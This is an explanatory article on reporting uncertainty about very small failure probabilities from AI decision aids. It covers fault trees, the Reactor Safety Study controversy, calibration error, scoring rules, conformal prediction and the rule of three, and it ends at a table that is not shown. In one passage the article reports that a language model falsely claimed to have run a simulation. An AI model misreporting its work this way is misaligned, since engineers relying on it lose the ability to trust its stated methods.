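# How AI decision aids should report uncertainty about very small failure probabilities

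## What a tiny failure probability says and what can be unknown about it

An AI decision aid is a computer system whose output a person uses to make a decision. An engineer who asks one whether a piece of equipment will fail may get an answer such as two in a million. This is a tail probability, the probability of a rare, extreme outcome, usually below one in ten thousand. Tail probabilities are hard to check because equipment that fails so rarely may never fail while it is being observed. Nuclear engineers have struggled with this problem since the 1950s and have developed conventions for stating what they do not know about very small probabilities. Machine learning has its own conventions, which work best for probabilities large enough to check against outcomes.

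Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), use an example small enough to work by hand. Two motor-operated valves sit in parallel, so that water flows if either of them opens. The system fails only if both fail to open on demand. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.0015, or 15 failures in 10,000 demands. Suppose that an engineer gives these facts to an AI aid and asks how likely the system is to fail. The aid multiplies:

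0.0015 × 0.0015 = 0.00000225 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁶

and answers "about two in a million".

### What the figure counts

Before using this answer, the engineer needs to know which event it covers. Here, the event is both valves failing to open. A valve that opens halfway, or a minute late, may do as much harm as one that stays shut, so somebody has to decide whether such cases count as failures. That decision also affects the 0.0015. Drouin and colleagues point out that maintenance records often leave it unclear whether a fault would have stopped a component from doing its job.

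Exposure matters just as much, because the valves' figure is per demand. If operators call on the valves once a month, the expected number of system failures is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or one in 37,000 years. If they use them daily, it is one in about 1,200 years. With daily use, an engineer who mistook "two in a million" for a yearly figure would underestimate the expected number of failures per year by a factor of 365.

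A failure probability also depends on the conditions. A valve that works reliably in a cool, clean room may not work in one that has lost its cooling, and the room is most likely to lose its cooling in an emergency. Finally, the population matters, both the valves that supplied the data and the valves that the decision concerns. Analysts typically estimate one pump's failure rate from experience with all "similar" pumps, and they do the same for valves. The decision may also concern many valves. A company with 100 such pairs, each used monthly, should expect a system failure among them about once in 370 years.

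The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full-scale attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants, shows how much these choices can change a number. The figures below all come from its summary and concern the same kind of reactor.

| Event | Exposure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor core melts | One reactor for one year | 1 in 20,000 |
| A reactor core melts | 100 reactors for one year | 1 in 200 |
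| An accident kills 1,000 people or more | One plant for one year | 1 in 100 million |
| An accident kills 1,000 people or more | 100 plants for one year | 1 in 1 million |
| A reactor accident kills a particular person living in the area | One year | 1 in 5 billion |

The largest and smallest figures differ by a factor of 25 million, so a speaker could alarm or reassure an audience without misquoting any of them.

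### How analysts build it

The method behind the table is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident into chains of simpler events and combines their probabilities. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, sums it up in three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Analysts answer them with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree runs the other way. It starts from an unwanted event and traces back the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. For the two valves it looks like this:

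```
          No flow when needed
              2.3 × 10⁻⁶
                   |
                  AND
           ________|________
          |                 |
    Valve A fails     Valve B fails
      to open           to open
      0.0015            0.0015
```

An AND gate requires every event below it to happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if the events are independent. An OR gate requires only one of them, so the analyst can add the probabilities when they are small. If one relay sent the opening signal to both valves, its failure would join the tree through an OR gate above the AND. The analyst would then add the relay's full failure probability to the total, however reliable the valves were.

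A reactor's fault trees contain thousands of components, and computers search the trees for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the unwanted event. The valve tree has one cut set, {A, B}. The usual result for a whole plant is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year.

This method is useful because it lets analysts estimate how often a system fails when nobody has ever seen it fail. Single valves fail often enough to leave records. The pair may never have failed together, so analysts calculate its 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ from those records and the diagram. If the diagram is wrong, good records will not correct the estimate.

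### What can be unknown

Analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of events, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Whether valve A opens on the next demand is an aleatory uncertainty, and Drouin and colleagues treat this kind as something no further study would remove. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the analyst may not know whether 0.0015 is the right value, or whether multiplying is correct. A full PRA result therefore contains both a probability of failure and a description of how far the analyst trusts that probability. An aid that answers only "about two in a million" omits that description.

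PRA practice divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values for a model's inputs. Valves seldom fail, so the records contain few failures and fit a range of failure probabilities. Analysts express that range as a probability distribution, here with a mean of 0.0015. The spread of the distribution can affect the estimate as well as the confidence in it. When the analyst accounts for both valves' figures coming from the same data, the mean probability that both fail rises to 6.0 × 10⁻⁶.

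Model uncertainty, or model-form uncertainty, arises where analysts could represent part of the system in several ways and none is clearly more correct than the others. For example, an analyst can give a standby valve a fixed chance of failing at each demand, or assume that faults develop at a steady rate while the valve sits idle. Under the second assumption, a valve that passed a test last week is more likely to work than one that passed a year ago. Analysts may also be unsure whether a reactor emergency requires one pump or two, and the answer changes the structure of the fault tree. Drouin and colleagues concede that there is no precise line between parameter and model uncertainty, since a new parameter value can amount to a slightly different model. They separate the two because analysts treat them differently. Analysts give parameters probability distributions, but they usually pick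 one model and then check whether a credible alternative would change the assessment.

Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. The analysis of a plant may have no earthquake model, or analysts may have no agreed way to represent ageing equipment or poor management. Others are things nobody has thought of. The tree above has no branch for a fire, or for a maintenance worker who left a third valve shut upstream. An analyst who knows of an omission can calculate an upper bound for it. Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins, for unknown omissions.

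*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of decisions whose effects last for decades or a century, deals with deep uncertainty. It defines this as a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that describes the situation, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. It recommends looking for actions that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures instead of optimising for a best guess. Ordinary valves with a long service record hardly fit the definition, but a new kind of valve, under software control in a plant that nobody has yet built, might. Reporting a single failure probability for such a valve would then hide a disagreement.

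Calibration is a separate idea, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on many days, and it rains on about a tenth of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of a set of statements, so one answer about one pair of valves cannot show it. With tail probabilities, even a large set helps little. Suppose the aid gives its estimate of two in a million for a thousand separate systems, each of which then faces one demand. The chance of seeing any failure is about 0.2 per cent if the aid is right and about 2 per cent if the true probability is ten times higher, so a thousand successes is the likely result in both cases.

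The aid can also make mistakes, which the fault tree for the valves does not include. It might misread a yearly rate as a rate per demand, invent the 0.0015, or multiply the valves' failure probabilities even though the valves share a power supply. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply PRA to AI systems as possible sources of harm and find that the method needs changing. Engineers cannot split a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can split a power grid into transformers and breakers. Where data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands an order of magnitude wide to precise probabilities. A precise figure for the valves therefore does not come with an equally precise figure for the aid's reliability.

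### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

American regulators encountered implausibly small accident probabilities before they had a method for calculating them. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, polled experts in 1957 about a catastrophic reactor accident. The AEC settled on a probability of around one in a million per reactor per year but admitted that no one would ever know the exact value. In the mid-1960s, a contractor working from sparse data estimated the rate of major accidents at no more than one per 500 reactor-years. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. The AEC's staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

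The worst case involved reactors that fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". The AEC staff put the unreliability of shutdown systems at one in 1,000, about 400 billion times General Electric's figure. The staff then adopted an informal goal of one in ten million for any single type of accident, but confirming that a plant met it would have taken generations of operating experience.

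The AEC commissioned the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its report number, WASH-1400, to replace such guesses with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people for three years. Their summary gave the very small probabilities in the table above, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. Commercial reactors of this type had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. One melt per 20,000 reactor-years would mean an average of 0.01 melts in that time, and ten times that rate would mean 0.1. No melts were likely at either rate, so 200 reactor-years were too few to distinguish the two, even though the second rate lay outside the stated uncertainty. The NRC granted that nobody could prove the team had considered every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an important one.

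After misgivings in Congress, the NRC asked an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were confident that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, questionable statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several components at once.

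The reviewers could not say whether the result was too high or too low because they had no way to judge the relative size of the errors in each direction. Rasmussen's team had given no credit for the way operators improvise during an accident, and regulatory caution had influenced many of the inputs. Both pushed the result up. Weak treatment of common causes and possible gaps in the list of accidents pushed it down. The reviewers also held that a fault tree can never be complete in the mathematical sense, which leaves any such calculation open to revision. Even so, they called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, wrote in a footnote that he doubted PRA could give high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than the limit set by experience.

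In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the agency's response (Hendrie, 1979). The commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded its estimate of the overall accident risk as reliable. Staff could still use PRA to compare designs or rank accident sequences where the data allowed. If they quoted the overall results, however, they had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of placing much confidence in estimates far below what experience had established. The NRC's next large study, in 1990, also warned about very low figures. The earlier study's rankings held up better than its totals. It had picked out small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, and Wellock credits it with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

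The nuclear industry, through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), sponsored a reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*. The firm's analysts agreed with the reviewers on most issues but thought they could tell whether the study's numbers were too high or too low. They judged its mean most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. Although they were defending the study, they also considered its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

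The factor of 4 appears again in *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal paper that compared the study's predictions with the operating record of American, foreign and US Navy reactors. According to the paper, the study's median could be too low by a factor of at most 4, and its uncertainty could grow by at most the same factor, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier 13. Years without a core melt put an upper limit on how likely a melt can be, though the limit applies to commercial plants only to the extent that naval and foreign reactors resemble them. Those years set no lower limit, so the operating record alone could not show that the study's mean was twelve times too high.

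## Find out how the AI produced the number and how well such numbers are calibrated

An aid that answers "about two in a million" may have multiplied 0.0015 by itself, found the figure in a manual, taken it from a classifier's output, or written it without a calculation or source. The answer looks the same in each case, but these methods deserve different amounts of trust. The engineer should therefore ask which one the aid used and request evidence that somebody else can check.

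Until the engineer has that evidence, they can rely only on the figure for a single valve. Both valves can fail only if valve A fails, so the pair fails on at most 0.0015 of demands, as long as 0.0015 covers every cause of failure. That upper limit is about 670 times higher than the aid's answer, and the whole difference comes from the assumption that the valves fail independently.

### Routes to a figure

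| Route | What the figure can support | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from a source | As much as the source supports, for the equipment it describes | The document and the page |
| Computed by code or a fault tree | The arithmetic, given the inputs and the model | The code or tree, the origin of each input, and a record of the run |
| Read off a classifier's score | A ranking of cases, and a probability only after comparison with outcomes | Test results for similar cases with similar scores |
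| Stated by a language model | A guess, as good as the model's record on such questions | Results for the same model and prompt on questions with known answers |

Copied figures are the easiest to check. The engineer opens the document and looks for the number, its units and the equipment it describes. Even a full citation needs this check, because language models sometimes cite documents that do not exist. Some systems reduce this risk by looking figures up in a chosen database. *KRAIL* (2024), for instance, describes a framework that estimates basic human error probabilities using a language model and IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC's collection of data on human error. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, points out that even after retrieving the right paragraph, a model may apply it at the wrong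 stage of an analysis or blend it with assumptions about the plant.

A calculation is also easy to check if the aid provides the code or the fault tree. The engineer can rerun it and change an input to see whether the result changes as expected. Doubling each valve's failure probability to 0.003 should quadruple the answer to 9.0 × 10⁻⁶. If the answer stays at two in a million or only doubles, it did not come from multiplying the valves' failure probabilities. A successful rerun confirms the arithmetic, but not that 0.0015 is right for these valves or that they fail independently.

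A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. For example, it might use vibration recordings to sort valves into "will open" and "will stick", giving each class a score between 0 and 1. Developers often treat the score as a probability, but valves with a score of 0.01 for sticking won't necessarily stick one time in a hundred. To find out whether they do, someone has to compare the scores with how often the valves stuck.

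Language models also compute scores of this kind, a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) tested whether these probabilities follow the numbers in a prompt. If the text describes a fair coin, for example, "heads" and "tails" should be equally likely to come next. Even the best models did poorly in simple cases like this. GPT-4o mini often picked whichever option came first in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B often picked the second, regardless of the odds. If an engineer uses the model's probability for the word "fail" as a valve's failure probability, the number may reflect the order of words in the prompt rather than the valve's chance of failing.

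A verbalised probability is one that a language model states in its text. If the model first writes out a calculation, the engineer can check the steps. Otherwise, the figure resembles the opinion of an expert with an unknown track record. Asking for an explanation helps only if it contains something the engineer can check, because a model can also produce a plausible explanation for a wrong figure. Several such opinions may be more useful than one, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as members of an expert panel.

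### Language models that run the analysis

*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares failure probabilities computed by running code with those a language model gives when asked directly. The researchers' system takes a written description of a structure, such as a steel column under load, and returns the probability that it fails. Language models interpret the description, choose a method and write the code. A separate program with no language model in it then runs the code and extracts the probability. The researchers tested the system on 20 problems they had written by hand. They then gave the same problems to Gemma 4 26B, the open model behind most of the system, and asked it for the answers directly, with no tools and its reasoning mode off.

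The median error was 3.8 per cent for the system and 76.6 per cent for the direct answers. The system was off by more than half in 2 of the 20 problems, and the direct answers were off by that much in 12. For a containment structure with a failure probability of about 4 in 100,000, the direct answer was too low by a factor of more than 10,000. For the steel column, it was almost nine times too high. Gemma introduced its steel column answer with the words "Running this simulation yields the following approximate values", although it had no way to run anything. An engineer therefore needs the record of a run rather than a description of one.

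Six of the problems had reference probabilities below 0.1 per cent. The researchers obtained these values by simulating up to 82 million random cases or, for the offshore platform and the parallel system, by using a sampling method designed for rare events.

| Problem | Reference value | System's value |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Containment | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
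| Resistance against load | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Concrete in compression | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Parallel system | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Frame of an offshore platform | 9.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Running real code did not stop the system from choosing a poor method. For the offshore platform, it used the first-order reliability method, which replaces the curved boundary between safe and failed states with a flat one, and the result was about eight times too low. The same method put the failure probability of a bridge girder at 0.12 per cent instead of 2.3 per cent, and Gemma's direct answer was closer. It is therefore worth asking for a second method on the same inputs, especially when the first relies on an approximation.

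The 20 problems also came with the information needed to solve them, including the distribution of each input. They test whether the system solves a stated problem correctly, which is easier than describing a real structure correctly. For the valves, any current model can multiply 0.0015 by 0.0015, but deciding whether that is the right calculation is harder.

Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, studied this harder part of the work in human reliability analysis, the branch of PRA that estimates how often people fail at a required action. They had Claude Opus 4.1 invent two accidents in which a tube ruptures inside a steam generator, one simple and one with extra equipment failures and a reduced crew. The model then analysed the operators' tasks with IDHEAS-ECA, an NRC method, and two experts in the method reviewed the result.

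The accidents were technically coherent, though some of the pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. The analysis was less convincing. It skipped required steps, including the timeline and task breakdown, split up actions that analysts usually treat as one, and borrowed terms from other methods. It also drew conclusions about "dominant failure modes" before anybody had calculated an error probability, and one reviewer asked what the phrase meant. The test covered one model and one type of accident, and the model had no plant documents to work from. The analysis included no probabilities, so the test cannot show how accurate they would have been.

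Hildebrandt's later paper proposes making the model attach evidence to every value. The model works through the method one step at a time and gives each claim a status, such as "unsupported", "source-present", "analyst-judgement-required" or "reviewed-accepted". The analysis stops if a document is missing. For the valves, 0.0015 would be "source-present" once the aid linked it to a maintenance record, and "reviewed-accepted" once an engineer confirmed that the record covered the same kind of valve. The claim of independence would stay "unsupported" until somebody checked for shared relays and power supplies. Hildebrandt illustrates the scheme with an invented case, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

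### How to measure calibration

An engineer can't rerun a calculation to check a classifier score or verbalised probability, so has to check how well similar figures have matched outcomes in the past. Meteorologists have checked their forecasts against outcomes since the early 1900s. The usual method sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent. In each bin, testers compare the average forecast with the observed frequency, which is the share of cases in which the event happened. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the average forecast for each bin, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

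Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between forecast and frequency:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |fₘ − pₘ|

Here N is the total number of forecasts, nₘ is the number in bin m, pₘ is their average and fₘ is the observed frequency. Suppose that an aid forecasts whether each of 1,000 valves will fail within a year, with these results:

| Bin | Valves | Average forecast | Failures | Observed frequency | Gap |
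|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 900 | 2% | 27 | 3% | 0.01 |
| 10–20% | 80 | 15% | 16 | 20% | 0.05 |
| 20–30% | 20 | 25% | 8 | 40% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.016, an average gap of 1.6 percentage points.

Suppose 500 of the valves in the lowest bin had forecasts of two in a million, but their true failure probability was one in a thousand. Correcting all 500 forecasts would lower the ECE only from 0.016 to 0.0155. The forecasts were too low by a factor of 500, but ECE measures differences, not ratios, and the difference here is less than 0.1 percentage points. The error would also be hard to see on a reliability diagram, where the two probabilities would be about a millimetre apart even if the diagram were a metre wide.

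Errors within a bin can also cancel out. If half the forecasts are 0.0001 and half are 0.0019, and every true probability is 0.001, the average forecast is right even though half the forecasts are ten times too low. Narrower bins would separate the two groups, but each bin needs enough cases to contain some failures. A bin for forecasts of one in a million would need about a million cases for testers to expect even one failure.

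ECE is a rough measurement even for ordinary probabilities. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) note in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* that estimates from limited data can be biased and highly variable, and that the estimate will probably be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. They derive a confidence interval for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If the interval includes zero, a developer can argue that the test data do not distinguish the model from a calibrated one. This argument is too easy to make for tail probabilities, because a test will usually contain no failures.

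### Scoring rules for rare events

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score of a forecast p is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Both rules are proper, but they score small probabilities very differently.

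Suppose that the true failure probability q is 10⁻³ and the aid's forecast p is 10⁻⁶. Compared with a forecast of the true value, the expected extra penalties are:

Brier: (q − p)² = 0.000999² ≈ 10⁻⁶

Logarithmic: q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.006

Under the Brier score, even a forecaster who knows the true probability expects a penalty of about 0.001, because nobody can predict which demand will fail. An error of a factor of 1,000 raises that penalty by only 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, the same error raises the expected penalty from about 0.008 to 0.014, which makes the error much easier to detect.

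That signal comes entirely from the failures. When one occurs, the aid's forecast receives a penalty of 13.8, while the true probability receives 6.9. On each demand without a failure, the aid's forecast scores slightly better than the true probability. A test of 500 demands has a 61 per cent chance of containing no failures, in which case the aid's wrong forecast gets the better total score. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of exactly zero if the event happens, so one such forecast can decide a comparison.

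Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a rule for comparing methods that estimate very small probabilities. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss compares an estimate p with the true probability q, where researchers know it:

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The integral adds up the error between the truth and the estimate, with more weight on the part nearest zero. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. An estimate ten times too low receives a larger penalty than one ten times too high when α is above 1.5, and a smaller one when α is below 1.5.

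Parulekar and Liu multiply each penalty by q^(α − 2 − γ) to average over many events. With γ = 0, an estimate that is ten times too low gets about the same penalty whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. A higher γ gives the rarest events more weight. The older Itakura–Saito loss is the case where α = 2 and ε = 0.

The table applies these rules to 1,000-fold errors in each direction, with γ = 0 and ε too small to matter. The rules use different scales, so figures are comparable only within a row.

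| Rule | Truth 10⁻³, estimate 10⁻⁶ | Truth 10⁻⁶, estimate 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Logarithmic | 0.0059 | 0.0010 |
| SPB, α = 1.5 | 59 | 59 |
| SPB, α = 2 | 992 | 5.9 |

Choosing α means deciding how much worse it is to accept an unsafe system than to spend money on a safe one. The choice can change which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu tested estimators on small language models, where the rare event was a particular token being the model's top choice, with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Their own rare-event sampling method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it.

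Nobody knows the true probability for the two valves, so the SPB loss cannot score the aid's answer about them. It can only help an engineer choose between aids, by scoring each on problems with known answers.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range of answers instead of a probability, with a guarantee on how often the true answer will fall outside the range. Suppose an aid predicts how many seconds a valve will take to open. An engineer tests it on n valves not used in its training and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a miss rate of α, the engineer takes the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and allows that margin on either side of later predictions. With 99 valves and a miss rate of 5 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest error.

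The guarantee requires the new valve to be exchangeable with the test valves, so that its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 test valves and one new one, the ranking has 100 places, and only the top five lie beyond the margin. The guarantee does not depend on how the aid works, which makes the method attractive for AI systems that nobody can inspect.

The same argument also sets a limit. The new error may be larger than all n test errors, which happens with a probability of 1/(n + 1), and no margin taken from the test can exclude that. The engineer therefore needs 1/(n + 1) to be no larger than α, which means:

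n ≥ 1/α − 1

Guaranteeing a miss rate of 5 per cent takes at least 19 test cases, one in a thousand takes 999, and one in a million takes 999,999. With fewer cases, only an infinite range keeps the guarantee. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve will open, the equivalent is an answer that includes both outcomes.

Even a million test cases would not give the engineer a failure probability for this pair of valves. The miss rate is an average over all cases, so predictions for valves in hot rooms could miss far more often than predictions for other valves. The guarantee also no longer holds if the new valves come from a different manufacturer or operate under different conditions.

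### How well language models' probabilities match outcomes

Most calibration tests of language models compare a model's confidence in its answers with the share it gets right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The six question sets ranged from science trivia to logic puzzles. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

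One of the question sets, LifeEval, is closer to the valve problem because the true probabilities are available. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, then estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers compared these probabilities with official American life tables. The models' average probability was 34.2 per cent for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6 per cent, and 80.5 per cent for the 20-year range, where the true figure was 92.0 per cent.

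The five models sold as reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE, at 0.025. This is a good result for everyday probabilities, but an average gap of 2.5 percentage points is about 11,000 times larger than the aid's figure for the valves.

Language models also favour round numbers. In LifeEval, 91.4 per cent of the chat models' probabilities and 61.1 per cent of the reasoning models' were multiples of 5 per cent. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values on a standard dataset of film reviews, and gave exactly 95 per cent more than half the time. They obtained finer distinctions by weighting each digit the model could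 have written by the probability the model computed for that digit.

Computed probabilities solve only part of the problem. In three of the models that Michael and colleagues tested, fewer than 1 per cent of the token probabilities were multiples of 5 per cent, but stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. Token probabilities also mislead once a model has named its answer in its written reasoning, because the model is then very likely to repeat that answer whether or not it is right.

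When a model answers in steps of 5 per cent, it cannot express a probability between 0 and 5 per cent. If the question calls for a smaller number, it can write 10⁻⁶ as easily as 10⁻⁴, but the studies of round numbers do not test whether its choice of exponent carries any information.

Forecasts of real events are more like failure probabilities than confidence in a quiz answer is. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and summaries of relevant news. The best model, o3, had a Brier score of 0.135, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. A group of expert forecasters did significantly better. o3's score worsened to 0.199 when Lu asked for the forecast as a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event.

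We can learn little from these scores about forecasts below 10 per cent. If a model forecast 9 per cent for events that really had a 1 per cent chance, its expected Brier score would worsen by 0.08², or 0.0064. That is less than the standard error of o3's score, which was 0.0097, so a ninefold error could go undetected.

Developers can try to correct a model's forecasts afterwards. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to turn another model's forecast into a distribution over the event's probability, much as PRA analysts do for a component's failure probability. They trained it on the outcomes of 7,824 questions and on human forecasts of the same events. The human forecasts matter because outcomes alone cannot determine how wide the distribution should be. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6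 and fit a single outcome equally well, but Beta(3, 2) is much wider and so represents more uncertainty.

The correction generally improved calibration, and the width of the distribution predicted errors better than stated confidence did. But the correction would not help with the valves, because the Metaculus data sort human forecasts into 100 bins, which puts one in a million and one in two hundred in the same bin.

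Models may also be least reliable on rare subjects, whatever the size of the probability. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the symptoms from 2,000 patient records and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses with a confidence for each. Eight open models, small enough for a hospital to run, put the right disease first in about 40 per cent of the less rare cases. For ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000, the best of the eight did so in 4.6 per cent of cases. Stated confidence stayed far too high on these cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, put the right disease first in 18.6 per cent of them, or 22.4 per cent with reasoning switched on.

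Better calibration cannot make a model reliable if nearly all its answers are wrong. If 4.6 per cent of its answers are right and doctors act only on the tenth of cases where it is most confident, at most 46 per cent of the answers they act on can be right, even if the model is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. A decision aid may also be wrong nearly every time about an unusual valve design that appears in few of its training documents.

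There is almost no evidence on how well calibrated these numbers are below 0.1 per cent. Among these studies, only the one by Jeon and colleagues compares a language model's stated probabilities with known values in that range. It covers six such problems and one model, which answered each problem once. The known values were calculated, so the study does not test the model against real equipment failures.

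Six answers are too few to establish the typical size of the error or even its direction. The models in LifeEval overstated low probabilities, while Gemma's answer for the containment structure was far too low, so the engineer has no basis for a standard correction. Newer models may do better. A company that wants to use an aid for valves could test it on problems with calculated answers near one in a million, using the same prompt and tools its engineers will use.

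## Work out how small a probability the evidence can support

An engineer who wants evidence about the valves themselves can start with the demands on which the pair has never failed. Suppose that the demands are independent of one another and that the pair fails on each with probability p. The chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

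(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. At 30 patients, the rule gives a bound of 10 per cent, and the exact bound is 9.5 per cent.

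To support the aid's figure of 2.25 × 10⁻⁶, the engineer needs about 1.3 million joint demands (demands on both valves at once) without a system failure. If operators use each pair monthly, one pair would take about 110,000 years to reach that number, and 100 pairs would take 1,100 years. A test rig that cycled a pair once a minute would take two and a half years, but it would wear the valves out, and results for a valve that moved a minute ago may not apply to one that has sat idle for a month.

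Even if the aid's figure of 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ were right, the pair would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1.3 million demands without a failure. For an even chance of passing, the pair's true failure probability would have to be about a quarter of that figure.

A realistic test is much shorter. After 1,000 joint demands without a failure, the upper bound is 0.003, which is about 1,300 times the aid's figure. The records for a single valve already give a tighter upper bound of 0.0015.

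### How the prior affects the answer

The rule of three gives a bound, but people often need a best estimate to make a decision. Bayesian analysis provides one by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about p before seeing the data. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b act like earlier counts of failures and successes. Its mean is a/(a + b). After n demands without a failure, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n), and its mean falls to a/(a + b + n).

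Analysts who want to add as little information as possible often use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). After n failure-free demands it gives:

mean = 0.5/(n + 1)

95 per cent upper bound ≈ 1.9/n

For the pair of valves, 1,000 failure-free demands give a mean of 0.0005 and an upper bound of 0.0019.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the prior matters. In its example, a contrast agent, which makes organs easier to see in scans, has caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, the same rate as the single valve. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The table gives estimates for the new agent and for a case with only 10 patients.

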